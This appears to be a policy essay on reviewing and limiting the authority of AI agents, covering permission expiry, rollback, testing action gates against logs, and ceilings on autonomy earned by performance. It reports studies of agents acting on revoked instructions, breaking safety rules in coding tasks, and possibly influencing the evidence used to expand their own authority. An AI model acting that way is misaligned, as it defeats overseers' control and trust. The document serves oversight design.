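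Reviewers need a deadline, because an open-ended hold would encourage teams to work around the procedure. If reviewers miss the deadline, the request should go to a senior manager. Approving it automatically would reward teams for sending more requests than reviewers can handle.

The hold must not delay security repairs, which the company can score afterwards if they add no authority. When a repair does add authority, such as permission for a scanner to read every mailbox, that permission could expire after 14 days unless the reviewers approve it. Without a limit like this, teams would soon describe ordinary features as urgent repairs.

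### Whether people remove permissions that nobody needs

The best evidence comes from reviews of employees' access, which financial and health regulations require many organisations to hold periodically. Ten experts surveyed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, on average, 23% of permissions in medium and large organisations were excessive. Yet in one case the paper cites, reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they checked.

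These figures come from different places, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. If both applied to a company whose agents held 4,000 permissions, about 900 would be unnecessary and the reviewers would remove 48.

Reviewers have good reasons to keep a permission. They get a complaint the same day if they remove one that somebody needs. Keeping an unneeded one usually causes no visible problem, and everyone who approved it earlier shares the blame if it does.

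Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 102 people, mostly students, played a manager reviewing 160 permissions, half of them unnecessary. The participants could work out every answer from a document they were given, and they had no colleagues who might complain. They still kept 56% of the permissions, and about a fifth of those they kept were unnecessary.

The review software preselected "keep" for one group, "remove" for another and nothing for the third. The "remove" group removed 77 permissions on average, compared with 66 in the "keep" group and 68 in the group with no default. The "remove" group also removed more permissions that were needed, so its overall accuracy did not improve. The default mattered most for people who were not trying. One participant in each of the first two groups accepted the default for every permission.

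An agent's permissions should expire unless someone renews them. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure* has a similar default for employees. The company removes someone's access if a manager and a reviewer cannot agree within seven days that it is appropriate.

Expiry could be easier to manage for agents than for employees, because the company can check its logs to see which permissions an agent has used. It could let unused permissions lapse without asking anybody and have reviewers look only at the rest. When a permission in regular use expires, the agent could still use it with a person's approval each time. The work could then continue, and having to approve each use would remind the team to apply for renewal.

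### Who decides, and how to go back

The person who approves an expansion should not belong to the team that wants it or have targets that depend on it. In a large company this could be someone in security or risk management, while a small company might ask a manager from another department. The reviewer needs the power to refuse, and should record the reasons for each decision so that the next reviewer can check whether they still hold.

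A refusal is easier if the company can return the agent to its earlier state, but switching off a permission may not do this. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still contained revoked instructions. Despite a rule in the prompt, the agents took the unsafe action in 116 of 900 trials. Of these, 83 came from one scenario about deleting backups, so the average is a poor guide to other tasks. In scenarios with no such rule, agents acted on revoked policies in 468 of 540 trials. Filtering what the agents could retrieve from memory reduced both numbers to zero.

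A company should therefore practise rolling an agent back before it has to. It can restore a copy of the agent to the baseline, check that old instructions, access tokens and helper agents are gone, and rerun the original tests. It should also have employees do the agent's work by hand for a day, because a rollback is of little use if nobody can take over.

### Testing the whole agent

In a full review, the baseline and the proposed version work through the same cases in a test copy of the company's systems, with invented suppliers and no real money. The cases should include ordinary work, long tasks in which the agent uses its memory, and attacks that work only if the agent has several permissions at once. For example, a tester could send an email with new bank details and follow it a week later with an invoice.

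Reviewers should also work out the worst the agent could do. The invoice agent may pay up to $500 at a time. If it can make one payment a minute during a 12-hour night, an attacker could take $360,000 before anyone arrives. Neither the payment limit nor the overnight work looks that dangerous on its own, and a limit on the nightly total would fix most of the problem.

Testing the parts separately can be misleading. In *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one agent started a coding task and another finished it. The second agent broke the safety rules in 17.8% of runs when it started with a clean workspace, but in only 11.5% when it took over from the first. Separate testing therefore made the second agent look worse than it was. It would also have hidden that both agents broke the rules in 8.5% of the joint runs, more than four times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

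The employees who supervise the agent are part of the system too. Reviewers can test them by mixing a few deliberately wrong drafts in with the normal ones and counting how many they catch.

### When old logs are enough

Full tests are expensive, so a company will want to know how much it can learn from logs it already has. Zhao and colleagues studied this question for agents whose actions pass through a gate. A second model rates the risk of each action, and the gate then allows the action, ends the task, or refuses the action and lets the agent try something else. To assess a new gate, the company would do the following:

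1. Declare the change, how much harm is acceptable, and how to count a task that the new gate would end.
2. Replay each logged task up to the first point where the new gate would have acted differently from the old one.
3. Use the logged outcome if the gates never differ. If the new gate would have ended the task, use the value declared at the start, such as a failure that keeps any harm already done.
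4. If the agent would have carried on in a different way, find matching cases in the log, rerun the task from a saved state, or calculate the best and worst possible outcomes.
5. Compare the result with the declared limit, and collect more evidence if it is still unclear whether to approve the change.

The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent has no information about the new gate. When the researchers mentioned the gate in the agent's prompt, the share of tasks that the gate ended rose by about seven percentage points.

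In the largest experiment, an agent did 7,200 coding tasks with a gate that allowed every action. Harm meant breaking one of four rules, such as changing files outside the workspace. The researchers then assessed two gates that refuse risky actions but let the agent retry. They would approve a gate only if they were confident that the agent would cause harm in at most 25% of tasks and succeed in at least 37%.

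| | Harm estimated from the log alone | Harm with reruns | Harm in a live test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that steps in during 14% of tasks | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Gate that steps in during 41% of tasks | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision, because it contained no refusals and so didn't show what the agent does after one. The researchers had saved the state of the workspace before each risky action, so they could rerun only the tasks whose outcomes they couldn't determine from the log. The stricter gate would have refused nothing in 4,271 tasks, and 387 of these caused harm. In another 92 tasks it would have refused only the last action, and 23 of these had already caused harm by then. The researchers reran the other 2,837 tasks, and 730 of the reruns caused harm. The estimated rate of harm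 under the stricter gate is therefore (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%.

A simpler method that treated every refusal as the end of the task would have led to a wrong decision. It would have put the harm from the looser gate at 24.45%, just under the limit, because it would have missed the harm the agent sometimes did when it tried again.

The reruns needed half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that could reliably reach both decisions. But if the company didn't already have the log and had to produce it, the live test would need less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together.

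The log is also more useful if it records when in a task harm occurred. Suppose a new gate would end a task at its third action. It would prevent harm at the fourth action but not at the second, and reviewers can't tell these cases apart if the log only records that harm occurred. In one set of 300 tasks, the researchers could guarantee with 95% confidence that harm would stay below 6.4% when the log showed its timing, but only below 15.9% when it didn't.

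Old logs are least useful when the model changes. The original model reproduced all 99 logged tasks, but a new model given the same inputs reproduced none. At step 6 of the invoice example, the company would therefore have to test the new model from the start of each task.

Most of these experiments also made controls stricter, but giving an agent more authority loosens them. Zhao and colleagues note that a log made under a strict gate does not show what the agent would do under a looser one. When the invoice agent starts to send its own email, the company can learn something from past drafts that employees sent unchanged. For drafts they corrected, it still has to find out what would have happened if the originals had been sent. It has no log of the agent making payments. Logs are therefore more useful for checking whether a new safeguard works than for checking whether a new power is safe.

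The experiments used two sizes of a single family of open models, in a coding environment and a simulated airline booking system, and the agents were not trying to evade oversight. The researchers checked that they had restored the files correctly, but did not check everything else that might affect a rerun. In all four comparisons, harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher in live tests than in reruns. A company whose estimate falls just below its limit should allow for this difference.

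### Autonomy earned by performance

A company could give an agent with a good record more freedom without a new review each time. The argument for this is that it would reduce approval fatigue, so people could save their attention for actions that are risky or hard to reverse. The company would relax approval for each kind of action as the agent proves reliable at it, and tighten approval again after a failure. The agent's autonomy would then depend on evidence from real work instead of a guess made at the start.

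Without further limits, however, this also lets an agent gain authority in small unreviewed steps. Each increase follows a good month, and nobody reviews their combined effect.

Zhang and Zhang propose two limits that good performance cannot change. The first is a ceiling, which the user sets when granting authority. If the agent's record supports a set of powers P and the ceiling is B, the agent gets only P ∩ B, the powers in both sets. The second is a list of changes that do not suspend the grant. Any other change, such as a switch to another supplier's model, suspends it even if the agent would stay within the ceiling.

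The proposal includes a proof that the agent can never exceed the ceiling if an outside monitor checks every action, correctly identifies its possible effects and is beyond the agent's control. The proof does not cover harmful actions below the ceiling, and no field data supports the proposal.

A running total works well with a ceiling that reviewers assess in advance. Suppose they assess the invoice agent at a limit of $2,000 per payment but start it at $500. The agent can then earn increases up to $2,000 without adding to the total, because the reviewers have already assessed it at that level. If they assess it only at $500, every increase should count toward the total.

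The company also has to check where the evidence comes from. Zhang and Zhang point out that test results and error rates often come from the same agent session that would gain authority, so the agent could influence them. They suggest requiring some evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature.

A clean record may also be weaker evidence than it seems. After 300 payments without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, assuming later payments are similar. When the company replaces the model, much of the record comes from a system it no longer uses.

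### How much work this would be

Suppose a company has 200 agents and each one changes eight times a year, which makes 1,600 changes. If every agent followed the invoice example, three of its eight changes would need a full review. That is 600 reviews a year, or about 12 a week. They would occupy five or six people full-time if each review took two working days, or about 27 people if each took ten.

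The invoice agent grows unusually fast, so a real company would probably need fewer reviews. If no agent changed, each would need only its yearly review, for a total of 200 across the company.

Raising the threshold might eliminate fewer reviews than managers hope. With a threshold of 20, the invoice agent would still need a review at step 3, when it can first send data out by itself. The running total would require a second review at step 7, and the rule on payments and unattended work would require a third at step 8, so there would still be 600 reviews.

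A team can save much more by planning all eight changes at the start and proposing them together. If the reviewers approve the plan, one review is enough, as with the FDA's plans for changes to medical software.

A supplier update that affects every agent at once could overwhelm the reviewers. If 200 agents like the invoice agent each have a total of 9 when a new model worth 6 points arrives, all of them need a review on the same day. The company could test the model once for everything the agents have in common, then review only what is different about each agent.

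Tired reviewers may approve proposals without reading them, as users do with an agent's requests. In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, the six people who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 91% for all participants. The company could limit how many reviews each person does in a week and occasionally submit a clearly unsafe proposal. If the reviewers approve it, the company knows they are overloaded or not paying attention.

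### NEPA's record of delay

Critics may fear that such a procedure would become as slow as American environmental review. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, and only 41% took two years or less. An agent that changed eight times a year would go through about 17 more changes in 2.2 years. Of the 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

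But the Council on Environmental Quality estimates that about 99% of federal reviews take a shorter form than a full statement. At the Department of Transportation, short assessments took 9.6 months on average, although this includes only those that started and finished between 2021 and 2023, which leaves out the slowest.

In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 reviews of energy projects and found that 91% used the lightest procedure, a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. Categorical exclusions cover types of action that do not normally have significant effects. This finding is encouraging for a procedure that lets most small changes through immediately. But it does not show that agencies applied the exclusions correctly, and the share of light reviews would also be high if developers were successfully splitting projects to avoid fuller review.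 The data are incomplete for the Forest Service and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agencies that lost the cases about the Idaho logging road and the Tennessee Gas pipeline.

The reviews are also only one cause of the delays. The official figures include periods when work stopped because an applicant changed its plans or ran out of money. Zapatka and Landau cite research showing that financing, staff shortages and supply problems also slow projects.

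Time limits seem to help somewhat. The median review time fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 in 2024, but Congress set its two-year limit only in 2023, so most of the improvement must have other causes. Reusing earlier work looks more promising. An agency can study a whole programme once and then write shorter "tiered" reviews of each project. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered statements were faster than ordinary ones, though their comparison left out the time spent on the programme study. Only about 12% of the longer reviews of low-carbon energy and electricity projects were programme studies or tiered reviews. Testing a new model once for 200 agents would follow the same principle.

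### What companies, customers and regulators could enforce

A company can enforce every part of the procedure on its own agents, much of it with software that blocks unregistered permissions, keeps the running total and lets permissions expire. But software cannot make a manager accept a refusal, and a company under pressure can raise its own threshold.

Business customers have less power to enforce reviews, but they can set requirements in their contracts. A customer could require a full review at least once a year, advance notice when an agent gains new access to its data, and the right to end the contract if it objects. It could also ask for the date of the last review and a list of changes since then, which would be hard for the supplier to provide without a register. A large customer could insist on these terms, but a small one would probably have to accept the supplier's. Insurers could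 ask for the same information before covering an agent's mistakes.

People without a contract, such as job applicants, depend on regulators. A regulator couldn't check 600 reviews a year at every company, but it could require companies to keep a register, hold reviews at fixed intervals and record the changes they considered too small to review. It could then inspect a sample, as the FDA can with decisions about medical software.

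A regulator could also set standards for logs. Zhao and colleagues note that the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, while California and New York impose reporting duties on large developers. None of these laws includes a general test for whether an agent's records are good enough to assess a change. A rule could require logs to show when harm occurred and which safeguards had already acted. Saved states can contain customers' personal data, so the rule would also have to limit how long companies keep them.

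To spare small companies, a regulator might apply these duties only to agents that can both make payments and work unattended. The rule would have to treat agents that exchange data or instructions as a single agent, or companies could avoid the duties by splitting the two abilities between two agents.
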